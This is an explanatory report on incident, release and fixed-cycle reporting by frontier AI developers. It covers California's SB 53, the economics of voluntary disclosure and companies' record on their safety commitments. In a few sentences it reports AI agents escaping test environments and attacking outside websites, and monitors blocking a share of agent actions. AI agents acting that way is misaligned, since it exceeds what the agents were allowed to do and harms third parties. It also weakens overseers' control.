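# Mandatory periodic reporting and voluntary disclosure by frontier AI developers

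## What do AI developers report, and what makes reports comparable?

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These frontier models are the most capable foundation models at a given time, so which models qualify changes as more capable ones are released. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes foundation models as general-purpose technologies that take large amounts of data and computing power to build and can then power many different applications.

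Developers hold most of the detailed information about frontier AI models, including what they see in training runs, internal safety tests and the logs of their agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision). Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) start from that imbalance in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* and argue that governments and the public could respond better to risks if developers shared safety-critical information. Disclosure is mandatory when a law requires it and voluntary otherwise, even if the company promised it beforehand.

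So far, lawmakers have mostly decided which developers a law covers by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's frontier AI act, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the text archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25.

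### What sets off a report

A release report, which companies usually call a system card or model card, comes out with a new model. It describes what the model can do, how the developer tested it and what risks the testing found. Because these reports are tied to launches, a company that launches five models in a year publishes five reports, and a company may publish nothing about its strongest model if only its own engineers use it.

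A developer must file an incident report when a defined kind of harmful or dangerous event occurs. US state laws call such an event a critical safety incident. The number of reports a government receives therefore depends on how many events happen, how broad the definition is, and whether developers notice the events.

Fixed-cycle reports are due at set intervals, whether or not anything has happened. SB 53 requires developers to summarize the risks from internal use of their own models every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary safety framework, commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Unlike system cards, these reports will not accompany each new model. Each one covers the company's public models, and its riskier internal ones, as of a date no more than 30 days before publication.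 If Anthropic decides that a model in internal use poses significantly more risk than any it has publicly analysed, it has 30 days to publish an additional analysis.

With a fixed reporting schedule, readers who expect a report in March can see in April that it is missing. A developer with nothing to report can also be required to file a nil return, a written statement that there was nothing to report in the period. Incident reporting alone has no equivalent. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but a developer sends nothing if it had no incident or if it failed to notice one.

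### Compulsory, public, standardised, checked

Reports by AI developers can be mandatory or voluntary, public or confidential, in a set format or one the company chooses, and checked by an outsider or taken on trust. Almost any combination is possible, so making reports mandatory does not settle what the public will learn, though people often talk as if it does.

Anthropic's voluntary Risk Reports are more accessible to outside researchers than the incident reports California requires. Anyone can read the Risk Reports, apart from the redactions, but the public cannot read the incident reports because the act exempts them from the state's public records law.

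According to AGORA's copy of the act, California's incident form must include four things: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident was associated with internal use. It has no required field for how heavily the model was in use. For the release report, the act lists topics (risk assessments, their results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement) but sets no unit or scale, so two companies could comply in full and publish nothing that a reader could compare.

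SB 53 is meant to have companies disclose information and government bodies verify it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026; lead writer Scott Singer), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes much of this as unfinished, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should triage incident information. An earlier draft of the bill would have required developers to hire outside evaluators. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), legislators removed that requirement, and the final text only requires developers to disclose how much they used them.

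Some disclosures are partly voluntary and partly mandatory. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and comply with a safety framework that describes how it assesses and limits severe risks. The act names ten subjects for the framework but leaves most of the substance to the company. For example, no law requires a developer to promise that an outside laboratory will test every model before release, but if its published framework includes that promise, skipping the test breaks the law. The company can still change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

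This arrangement makes previously unenforceable promises enforceable, and it also gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise less. Anthropic keeps the two kinds of commitment apart by handling SB 53's definitions in separate compliance frameworks, according to a footnote in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The act also bars a frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models. As worded, this ban applies to any such statement, including one in a purely voluntary document, unless the company made it in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

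### Four tests for a body of reports

Even a good report describes only one company, so anyone who wants to understand the industry has to combine many reports. Whether that works depends on the reports' coverage, comparability and reliability, and on whether their figures can be added up.

Coverage is the share of the relevant developers, models or events that the reports include. Compute thresholds can leave gaps in it. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, says the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish concluded that a threshold of 10^26 alone can miss capable models, and that reliance on it had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that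 hosts AI models, outside the rules. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June.

Under California's SB 53, a company that has trained even one model above the compute threshold counts as a frontier developer. But it must report incidents only if they involve its frontier models, and the act merely encourages it to report accidents with smaller ones. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total and that Anthropic's figure already includes both, so counting them does not bring that figure up to the threshold. One reply noted that the company's largest models may still exceed it. Outsiders mostly cannot tell, since AI companies usually keep their training compute secret. A regulator that wants to know which companies its rules cover therefore has to ask the companies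 themselves, including those the rules may not cover.

Reports are comparable when they use the same definitions, units, period and scope, so that a difference between two reports reflects a difference between two companies. Differences in definitions cause most of the problems. In SB 53, "catastrophic risk" means a risk of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Anthropic's policy uses the phrase in its plain sense, roughly existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. Even one company's documents can therefore use the phrase for different risks, depending on whether they follow the law's definition or the company's own.

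Governments also have trouble defining what companies must report. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a US think tank, warns that "critical safety incident" could meet the same fate as the federal cyber incident law of 2022, which still lacked a settled definition of a reportable incident four years after passage. Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting with a narrow set of harms, because broad criteria in other fields have sometimes produced so many reports that the important ones were hard to find. A bill analysis by the California State Assembly records that amendments narrowed some categories of incident to those that actually result in harm. The drawback of this approach became clear within a year, when AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and attacked outside websites. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety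 plans* (2026) describes the state's threshold for a reportable incident as high, and reports that the governor asked for ways to include such loss-of-control events.

Figures in the same units may not be comparable either. In December, Anthropic compared its training figures with OpenAI's. Both measured how well a model predicts text during its first stage of training, but the companies use different datasets, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes, so the comparison is rough.

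Combining developers' figures requires more information than comparing them. Two percentages may be comparable, but calculating a combined percentage requires the raw counts behind each. Adding counts can also double-count incidents. If one attacker uses models from two developers in a single break-in, both developers may correctly report it, and the total will show two incidents instead of one. An official who holds the full reports can spot the duplicate, which isn't visible in anonymised totals.

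A report is reliable if its statements are true and complete. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a review of Anthropic, which had given it internal data and interviews with staff. METR compared the company's public August risk report with the private version and other unpublished data. It found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" in Anthropic's AI development, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Redactions limited what METR could publish about the size of the understatement. The case complicates the arguments for both mandatory and voluntary reporting, because the flaw was in a voluntary report but became public through a review that Anthropic voluntarily allowed.

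Making reporting mandatory does not solve the problem by itself. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low compliance even with compulsory reporting of adverse reactions to vaccines, and they add that a company can only report events it is equipped to detect. A developer with excellent monitoring will therefore find more incidents than a careless rival, and will look worse if the two are compared only by the number of incidents.

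### Why twelve and three do not make fifteen

In a hypothetical case, three developers, A, B and C, operate AI agents. Developer A announces 12 incidents for the whole year, counting both actual harm and attempts that its monitors stopped. Developer B announces 3 for January to June, counting only events that harmed people or organisations outside the company. Developer C announces nothing.

A combined total of "15 AI incidents" would be meaningless because it mixes stopped attempts with real harm, mixes a twelve-month period with a six-month one, and counts C's silence as zero. It isn't even a minimum for harm, since most of A's 12 incidents may have harmed nobody. The counts also don't show that A is four times as bad as B.

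Suppose a regulator requires all three companies to report, on the same form, the events that harmed outsiders from January to December and the hours their agents ran. Those hours are the exposure, the amount of activity you divide a count by to get a rate.

| | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original announcement | 12 | 3 | none |
| Events that harmed outsiders, full year | 2 | 4 | 0 (nil return) |
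| Agent hours, full year | 40 million | 10 million | 0.5 million |
| Events per million agent hours | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0 |

Ten of A's 12 events were attempts that its monitors stopped, which leaves 2 harmful events. B had one more harmful event in the second half of the year, for a total of 4, whereas doubling its half-year figure would have given 6. The two companies' counts can now be added together, giving 6 events in 50.5 million hours, or about 0.12 per million. The ranking has also reversed, and B's rate is now eight times A's.

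A accounts for 80% of the two companies' combined hours. If both had the same underlying rate and the events were independent, A would have 2 or fewer of their 6 events only about 1.7% of the time. The difference in their rates is therefore probably real, assuming both companies detect harm equally well, which the form does not establish.

C's zero is weak evidence that its rate is low. At B's rate, C would average 0.2 events over half a million hours and record none in about four years out of five. By a standard rule of thumb, the highest rate reasonably consistent with no events is 3 divided by the exposure, which here is 6 per million hours, or fifteen times B's rate. The nil return is still more useful than no report, because it brings C into the coverage, supplies C's hours, and puts a statement on file that someone can later prove false.

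The shared definition excludes A's ten stopped attempts, which may be the most useful warnings in the set. A better form would have a separate line for them.

Anthropic has published figures showing that its monitors examined more than 1 billion decisions by its internal agents and blocked about one in 47,000, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). That is more than 21,000 blocked decisions, which would sound alarming without the total. These figures can be compared with another company's only if both companies define a decision the same way and set their monitors to block the same things.

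As of early December 2026, California, New York and Illinois have all enacted frontier AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's first combined report on incidents is due only from 1 January 2027, but the OECD has already combined companies' voluntary reports under the G7's Hiroshima Process. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that recommendations released by California's governor on 18 November would expand incident reporting and require independent testing. Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called voluntary measures insufficient and proposed a federal duty to report serious incidents publicly, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

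## Why do companies leave things out when disclosure is voluntary?

When disclosure is voluntary, companies tend to publish what makes them look good. In 1981, two economists showed that companies gain nothing by hiding bad news if readers expect them to hide it, because readers will then treat silence as bad news. Much of the later theory explains why this argument fails in practice.

### Why silence should count as bad news

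*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the argument with boxes of apples. A box can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside, and buyers know that the seller knows. The seller can be vague but can't lie, because anyone can count the apples after the sale. If the seller says only that the box holds at least six apples, buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, buyers should conclude that a seller who says nothing has an empty box. Every seller therefore does best by stating the true number.

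With many companies, disclosure spreads in steps, a process economists call unravelling. Suppose the companies' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each company benefits when readers believe its score is higher. If all of them stay silent, readers assume each one scores the average, 50, so every company above 50 gains by publishing its score. The companies still silent then average 25, so those between 25 and 50 publish too. The average of the rest falls to 12.5, and so on, until only a company that scores 0 has no reason to publish.

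Grossman's proof is shorter. Suppose two sellers whose products differ in quality make the same statement, so buyers can't tell them apart and offer a price between the two true values. The better seller could get more by stating its product's exact quality, which it is always free to do, so making the vague statement was a mistake. The result holds even for a monopolist who will never meet the same buyers again, which is when a seller has the most to gain by misleading them.

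Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who may conceal any of several pieces of data but not misreport them. The buyer assumes that whatever the salesman withholds is as unfavourable as it could be, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything. Milgrom also pointed out that this result depends on a demanding condition, that buyers can verify both the data and the statement "I have reported everything I know".

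If the argument held for AI developers, reporting laws would be unnecessary. Grossman drew that conclusion for cases in which disclosure is free, and added that broad disclosure laws can do harm. Sellers who fear being sued over an omission will disclose an enormous amount, much of it irrelevant, and buyers can no longer find what matters. But Grossman urged "extreme caution" about this policy conclusion, because the theorem fails once disclosure is costly.

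### Costs, doubt and trusting readers

In 1983, the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia added a fixed cost of disclosure to the theory. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richardson, 2001) summarises the result, which is that only companies with good enough news will disclose it, and the higher the cost, the better the news has to be. Writing the report may be the smallest part of that cost, since companies already collect much of the information for their own use and putting a document online costs almost nothing. Companies are often more afraid that competitors will learn from the report.

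Take the same scores from 0 to 100, and suppose that disclosure costs a company the equivalent of 10 points. A company with score *q* ends up with *q* − 10 if it publishes. If every company below some cut-off *t* stays silent, the silent companies average *t*/2, and readers credit each of them with that. A company exactly at the cut-off does equally well either way:

*t* − 10 = *t*/2, so *t* = 20.

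A company that scores 15 would end up with 5 if it published, but readers credit it with 10 if it says nothing, so it stays silent. A company that scores 30 would end up with 20 if it published, so it publishes. The companies that publish have scores from 20 to 100 and average 60, although the average for all companies is 50. If publishing cost 30 instead of 10, the same equation would give a cut-off of 60.

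| Cost of disclosing | Cut-off | Share that publish | Average of those that publish | Average of the silent | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 50 | none silent | 50 |
| 10 | 20 | 80% | 60 | 10 | 50 |
| 30 | 60 | 40% | 80 | 30 | 50 |

In this example, the average published score exceeds the average for all companies by exactly the cost of disclosure, and at a cost of 50 no company publishes. Readers know the average score of the silent companies, so they aren't misled, but at a cost of 30 they can't tell a company that scores 55 from one that scores 5.

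Silence is also hard to interpret when a company may have nothing to report. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) proposes this as a reason managers hold back information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move their company's share price without changing its future earnings. Investors don't assume the worst, on this account, because they can't tell a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news.

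Suppose again that disclosure is free, but 100 of 900 companies have never run the safety test. Of the 800 that have, the 200 with scores below 25 stay silent. The untested companies average 50 and the silent tested ones average 12.5, so the 300 silent companies together average 25. A company that scores 20 therefore gains by staying silent, and one that scores 30 gains by publishing. The published scores average 62.5, and the worst quarter of the tested companies stay hidden even though only one company in nine is untested.

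Even when every company has the information and can disclose it for free, the argument holds only if readers are suspicious enough. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game. A sender with private information chose whether to disclose it to a receiver, who then had to act. The researchers also asked senders what they expected receivers to do, and receivers what they believed about information that senders withheld.

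Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough when senders disclosed nothing, if they had no repeated feedback. Senders expected this, on average correctly, and how much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act.

This effect doesn't require many trusting readers. Suppose a quarter of readers credit any silent company with the overall average of 50, while the rest correctly work out the average of the silent companies. Companies that score below 20 will then stay silent, just as they do when disclosure costs 10 points. They average 10, but readers on average credit them with 20 (a quarter of 50 plus three quarters of 10). *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure* reaches a similar conclusion for product safety. In its model, a small share of buyers who always assume a product is very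 safe reduces firms' incentive to disclose and raises profits on both safer and less safe products.

A column on VoxEU, an economics site, concluded from the experimental work that policymakers should help customers understand what a company's silence means. For AI reports, publishing a list of the companies that reported nothing on a given subject would be a simple way to do that. Repeated feedback would be harder to provide, because a player in a laboratory can learn the hidden information minutes later, while a reader of a developer's risk report may never find out what the company left out.

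### What happens when someone averages the volunteers

The gap between 60 and 50 in the example is selection bias, an error caused by systematic differences between the cases in a sample and those left out. A synthesis report, which combines the disclosures of many developers, has the same bias if it covers only volunteers, and adding more reports from the same kind of volunteer won't remove it. If such a report finds that nine in ten participating companies test for a certain danger, that finding applies to companies willing to take part and may not hold for the rest.

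Trends can mislead even more than averages. Suppose the cost of disclosure falls from 30 to 10, perhaps because companies agree on a format that protects trade secrets. The share of companies that publish doubles from 40% to 80%, and the published average falls from 80 to 60. Anyone who follows the published average will think the industry has become less safe, although no company's score has changed and the public now knows more. If the cost rises instead, the industry will seem to improve as companies stop publishing.

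Readers can calculate a range for the true average only if a synthesis report states its coverage, meaning the share of companies that published. Suppose 40% of companies published, with an average score of 80. The other 60% could all score 0 or all score 100, so the true average is somewhere between 32 and 92. If readers also assume that none of the other companies would score higher than the lowest published score, which was 60, the upper limit falls to 68. That range is wide, but it contains the true average, which is 50 in this example, and the published average of 80 is well outside it.

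Companies also choose which results to include in their reports. Milgrom studied a salesman with more data than the buyer can absorb, and found an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the most favourable items. Suppose a developer runs ten independent safety tests, each equally likely to score anywhere from 0 to 100, and reports the best three. The expected average of those three is about 82. An equally good developer that runs three tests and reports them all has an expected average of 50. Milgrom's buyer allows for this by assuming that the unreported results are no better than the worst reported one. A table that copies the headline scores from each report without this correction would show the first developer well ahead. Transparency scores can avoid part of the problem if they also count what companies left out.

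The direction of the bias is less certain than its existence. In the example, every company pays the same cost to disclose, so silence always points to a low score. But if the developer with the best safety methods also has the most valuable secrets to protect, it may stay silent while weaker rivals publish, which could make the published average too low. Someone compiling a synthesis report can't tell from the companies' reports alone whether the average is too high or too low.

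### Can a duty to disclose discourage testing?

Mandatory disclosure requires the companies below the cut-off to report too, but a company that has to publish whatever it finds may decide not to look. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) model this choice in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*. Each firm can pay to find out how harmful its product is, and it may keep a bad result to itself only if disclosure is voluntary.

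In their model, a test is always worth more to a firm when disclosure is voluntary than when it is mandatory, for two reasons. A firm with a bad result can stay silent, and buyers can't distinguish it from firms that never tested. And a firm that hasn't tested does worse when disclosure is voluntary, because buyers suspect that it is hiding a bad result. If disclosure is mandatory, buyers know that a silent firm hasn't tested, so they assume its product causes average harm.

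In one of their examples, 90% of consumers value a product at 5 and the rest value it at 7. The product costs nothing to make. The harm it causes its user is 4 with a probability of 25%, and 6 otherwise. Learning the harm costs half the firms 0.2 and the other half 1.

When disclosure is mandatory, an untested firm can sell only to the consumers who value the product at 7, because the expected harm is 5.5. It charges 1.5 and earns 0.15 per potential customer. A firm that tests earns 1 if the harm is low and 0.1 if it is high, which averages 0.325. Testing therefore adds only 0.175, which is less than even the cheap test costs, so no firm buys one.

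With voluntary disclosure, a firm that finds high harm says nothing and earns 0.129 instead of 0.1. An untested firm's earnings fall from 0.15 to 0.129 because buyers suspect it of hiding high harm. The value of the test rises to 0.218, so firms whose test costs 0.2 run it. Some of them find low harm and announce it, and people who would have wrongly avoided the product buy it. Welfare (consumers' benefits minus all harm and costs) is 0.163 per potential customer, compared with 0.15 under mandatory disclosure.

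In a companion example, Polinsky and Shavell made low harm likely, with a probability of 80%. Mandatory disclosure is then better for society, by 0.79 to 0.70. Firms with cheap tests run them under either rule, so mandatory disclosure doesn't reduce testing, and it reveals the bad results. They couldn't find a simple condition for when each rule does better. They proved that in their model mandatory disclosure always makes testing less valuable to a firm, but leaves society worse off only in some cases.

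Polinsky and Shavell's case for voluntary disclosure depends on the good news it brings out. The additional bad results stay in the firms' files, so a government that collects warnings gains nothing from them. But a developer that privately discovers a dangerous behaviour can fix it before release, even if it never tells anyone. Their model leaves out this benefit because they assumed that firms choose how carefully to make the product before they learn how harmful it is. If private fixes are common, the argument for letting companies keep results to themselves is stronger than Polinsky and Shavell's numbers suggest.

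The main reply is to require testing as well as disclosure. Polinsky and Shavell accepted that if a government could perfectly regulate what firms find out, it should make them disclose it. But they doubted that governments know enough to regulate testing that well, and gave examples of how narrow testing rules can be. US rules required bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one, and didn't require them to test how long brake cables last. Mattress makers had to test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke was toxic.

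A duty to test AI models would have the same weakness, probably to a greater degree, because new models can do things that nobody thought to test for when the rule was written. Broader duties, such as a duty to look for severe risks using suitable methods, stay relevant longer but are harder to enforce. In California, large developers write the safety frameworks they must follow, so any discouragement from testing may first appear as frameworks that promise fewer tests.

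### How well the theory fits AI developers

All of these economic models describe sellers and buyers in general, so applying them to AI is an argument by analogy. Some of their assumptions fit well, since developers know far more about their AI models than outsiders do and have commercial secrets to protect. Outsiders often can't tell whether a company ran a particular test, or even whether an unreleased model exists, which is the doubt Dye described. Polinsky and Shavell argued that governments have an advantage here, because a private auditor can't certify that a firm doesn't know something, but a state can demand documents and testimony under oath.

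Grossman's example of a box of apples fits AI developers less well, because a law against false statements helps less when outsiders can't recognise them. A buyer can count the apples after buying the box. Outsiders can repeat some tests on a public model, but they can't check what happened in a training run or how engineers use an internal model. METR caught the understatement in Anthropic's August risk report only because the company gave it private data.

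Grossman also assumes that buyers know what to ask about. In a footnote, he conceded that a disclosure law seems useful when a product, such as a house, has so many possible defects that buyers don't know where to start. Frontier AI is more like the house than the apples. Readers won't treat a company's silence about a danger as bad news if they have never heard of the danger.

The theory also assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as good news. A test result showing that a model is very good at finding security flaws in software attracts some customers and worries regulators. A company may publish the result in its marketing and play it down in its safety report, so readers who know that companies publish good news still can't predict which results they will see.

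Whether companies disclose depends even more on who bears the harm. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, customers bear it, so they buy less when they suspect a product is dangerous, and the lost sales push firms to test and disclose. When AI agents attack outside websites, many victims aren't customers. Customers who aren't harmed have less reason to buy less from a developer that doesn't disclose such attacks, so market pressure to disclose is weaker than in the model. Polinsky and Shavell also found that mandatory and voluntary disclosure are equivalent if firms must compensate customers for all harm, whoever is at fault. That result doesn't carry over to catastrophes, because a company can't fully compensate victims when the damage exceeds its assets.

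The same difference affects how much testing a disclosure law would discourage. Firms in the model test only to sell more. AI developers run many tests because they need to know whether training is working, and a duty to publish those results is unlikely to stop them. Developers could more easily drop tests that only look for dangers, especially dangers to outsiders, and a duty to test would make the most difference for those tests.

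## Have AI companies kept their voluntary promises to disclose?

AI companies have kept some of their voluntary promises to disclose, but outsiders can't tell whether they have kept many of the others. In the best-documented case, 16 companies made commitments to the White House, and researchers found public evidence that the companies had done about half of what they promised. All 16 had described what their models could do, but only five had published anything that counted as evidence of how they protect those models from theft.

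Since 2023, six arrangements have called for companies to disclose information or allow outside checks, in addition to the G7's Hiroshima Process, whose reports the OECD collects.

| Arrangement | What companies provide | To whom | By when | If a company stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Reports on major new models, information about risks | The public, governments, other companies | No date | No penalty |
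| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | A safety framework with risk thresholds | The public | The February 2025 summit in France | No penalty, but outside groups keep lists |
| New Delhi commitments, February 2026 | Statistics on how people use their AI | The public | The next AI summit | No penalty |
| US testing framework, June 2026 | Access to unreleased models | The federal government | Up to 30 days before release | No formal penalty |
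| White House Accord, September 2026 | Audit findings | A committee of the company's own board | No date | No penalty |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Capabilities, known risks, test results, serious incidents | The public, and partners in a warning system | No date | No penalty |

Only the Seoul and New Delhi commitments set a calendar deadline for publishing something, so they are the only ones with a date that a company could miss.

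### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined in September and Apple in July 2024, but nobody was responsible for checking whether they kept their commitments. The companies promised to attack their own models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), share information about risks, and protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it). They also promised to reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-made images and audio, report publicly on their models, research risks to society, and help with major social problems.

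In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used the wording of the eight commitments to write 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point if its public documents up to the end of 2024 showed that it had met an indicator. The researchers ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis, so each company's score depended on what it chose to publish. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

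The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple scored lowest at 13%. Wang and colleagues report that the companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while those that signed in September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something, so they suspect that the first group's existing practices already fit the commitments better. If so, a high score doesn't show that the promise changed what a company did.

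Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of them scored zero. The next lowest average was 34%, for rewarding outsiders who find flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. They were also the only companies to show that their red-teaming covered every risk the commitment named.

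A zero means that the researchers didn't find enough public evidence, so it doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company could have protected its model weights well without disclosing how, since the details might help a thief. Wang and colleagues partly accept this reason for secrecy, but they point out that at least one company satisfied each of the three indicators on weight security, so the others could probably publish more than they do. Secrecy is much harder to justify for rewards, where eight companies scored zero, because a company that pays people to report flaws wants them to know about it.

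Some companies' scores are also inflated. Half of the 16 companies made no models that produce images or sound, but still got all four points for labelling such content. Without those four indicators, Anthropic would fall from 80% to 77% and Cohere, a Canadian developer, from 43% to 35%. The researchers also gave credit for a helpful step even if the company's other actions undermined it. Meta got its point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

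The scores are consistent with the theory that companies publish good news first. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps market them. OpenAI, which scored highest, did not earn the point for reporting its models' limitations.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The next promise was easier to check. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies told the British and South Korean governments that they would publish safety frameworks. According to the law firm Freshfields, each framework would state what level of risk the company considered intolerable, and the company would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. The companies agreed to release the details before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and to be open about how they carried out the commitments.

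Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to 20. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts 12 companies that have published a framework, or 60% of the signatories. As of December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six signatories that had published none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing practices without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

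Several companies published their frameworks only in the days around the February 2025 summit. That month the Midas Project, a watchdog group, checked each company against every part of the promise. Most fell short, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, according to *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), a press release in the Journal of Cyber Policy. The test was strict, because a company that left one promised element out of its framework failed along with a company that published nothing. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had published a draft and said a revised version would follow within three months, but the revision took six.

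The frameworks that did appear are hard to compare. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored all 12 against risk-management principles from older dangerous industries, such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Their more serious criticism is that many commitments are too vague for readers to predict what a company will do, or to determine afterwards whether it kept its word.

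Anthropic's 34% here is compatible with its 80% on the White House commitments because the two scores measure different things. Stelling and colleagues measured how far a framework falls short of practice in industries with decades of experience, while Wang and colleagues gave a point for meeting a minimum standard. Averaging the two wouldn't give a sensible measure of a company's openness.

Vague frameworks are a bigger problem now that SB 53 makes frameworks binding on large developers, because California can't enforce a promise if nobody can tell whether the company broke it.

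### Release reports that came late or not at all

The White House commitment on public reporting covers a model's capabilities, limitations, appropriate and inappropriate uses, safety tests and effects on society. Three releases in 2025 showed that it left a lot of room for disagreement about when a company has to publish a report.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a model card. Google told the news site TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. It published a short card about three weeks after the release, and outside experts complained that the card contained little about safety testing. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them and that the model had gone through rigorous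 safety checks, including by outside testers.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. It told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so would not get one. A month later it published some safety results for the model on a new web page. Whether OpenAI broke its July 2023 commitments depends on what "current" means in them. They apply to models more powerful than the "current" industry frontier, and they give GPT-4 as an example of that frontier. The commitments cover GPT-4.1 if "current" means July 2023, but not if it means the day of release, because OpenAI already had stronger models on the market by then.

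xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published a model card on 20 August, six weeks later. In the meantime one of its safety advisers said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but readers had no results to look at.

Google's and OpenAI's replies are weak because each company used a category it had defined itself ("experimental", "not a frontier model") to decide whether its promise covered the release. People outside the company could use the model regardless of its category. A reader who collected system cards in May 2025 would have found none for GPT-4.1 and no explanation in the other cards. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, replaces the company's judgement with a legal definition for the developers and models it covers.

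### What companies published before any law required it

Voluntary disclosure has still produced much of what the public knows about frontier AI. OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4 in March 2023, four months before the White House commitments. According to METR, companies began publishing safety frameworks in September 2023, two years before California enacted SB 53. These frameworks gave legislators working examples to build on, and Stelling and colleagues note that new laws increasingly make them part of their reporting requirements.

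By the end of 2024, 15 of the 16 White House signatories had told users what their models should not be used for. Anthropic had disclosed that it runs a programme against insider threats, and OpenAI and Microsoft had described how they limit access to model weights. More recently, companies have published Risk Reports, figures on blocked agent actions and accounts of the attack on Hugging Face. California's law still does not require some of these disclosures, such as the public accounts of incidents.

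It is harder to tell whether the promises led to the disclosures. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing what they did about each part and what they would have done anyway. None of the later arrangements in the table includes such a report, so their effect on disclosure will be uncertain too.

### New Delhi: usage data by the next summit

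The India AI Impact Summit in February 2026 paid less attention to safety than earlier summits, and its main promise on disclosure concerns the economy. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Indian developer Sarvam AI among the companies that endorsed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. One of the two commitments concerns testing AI in more languages. In the other, companies agreed to analyse and publish anonymised, aggregated information about how people use their systems (Fortune, 2026).

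Under the terms reported by the Indian news site ThePrint, companies will publish "statistical insights" by the next AI summit, either themselves or through an international project, as far as their privacy commitments to users allow. The stated purposes include improving policy on jobs and education and allowing meaningful comparison over time.

The next summit is planned for 2027, so no company has missed the deadline yet. Anthropic has published its Economic Index, which sorts conversations with its Claude models by occupation and task, since February 2025, and OpenAI released a large study of how people use ChatGPT in September 2025. These two companies mostly pledged to do what they were already doing, so the pledge will be a better test of companies that had published little.

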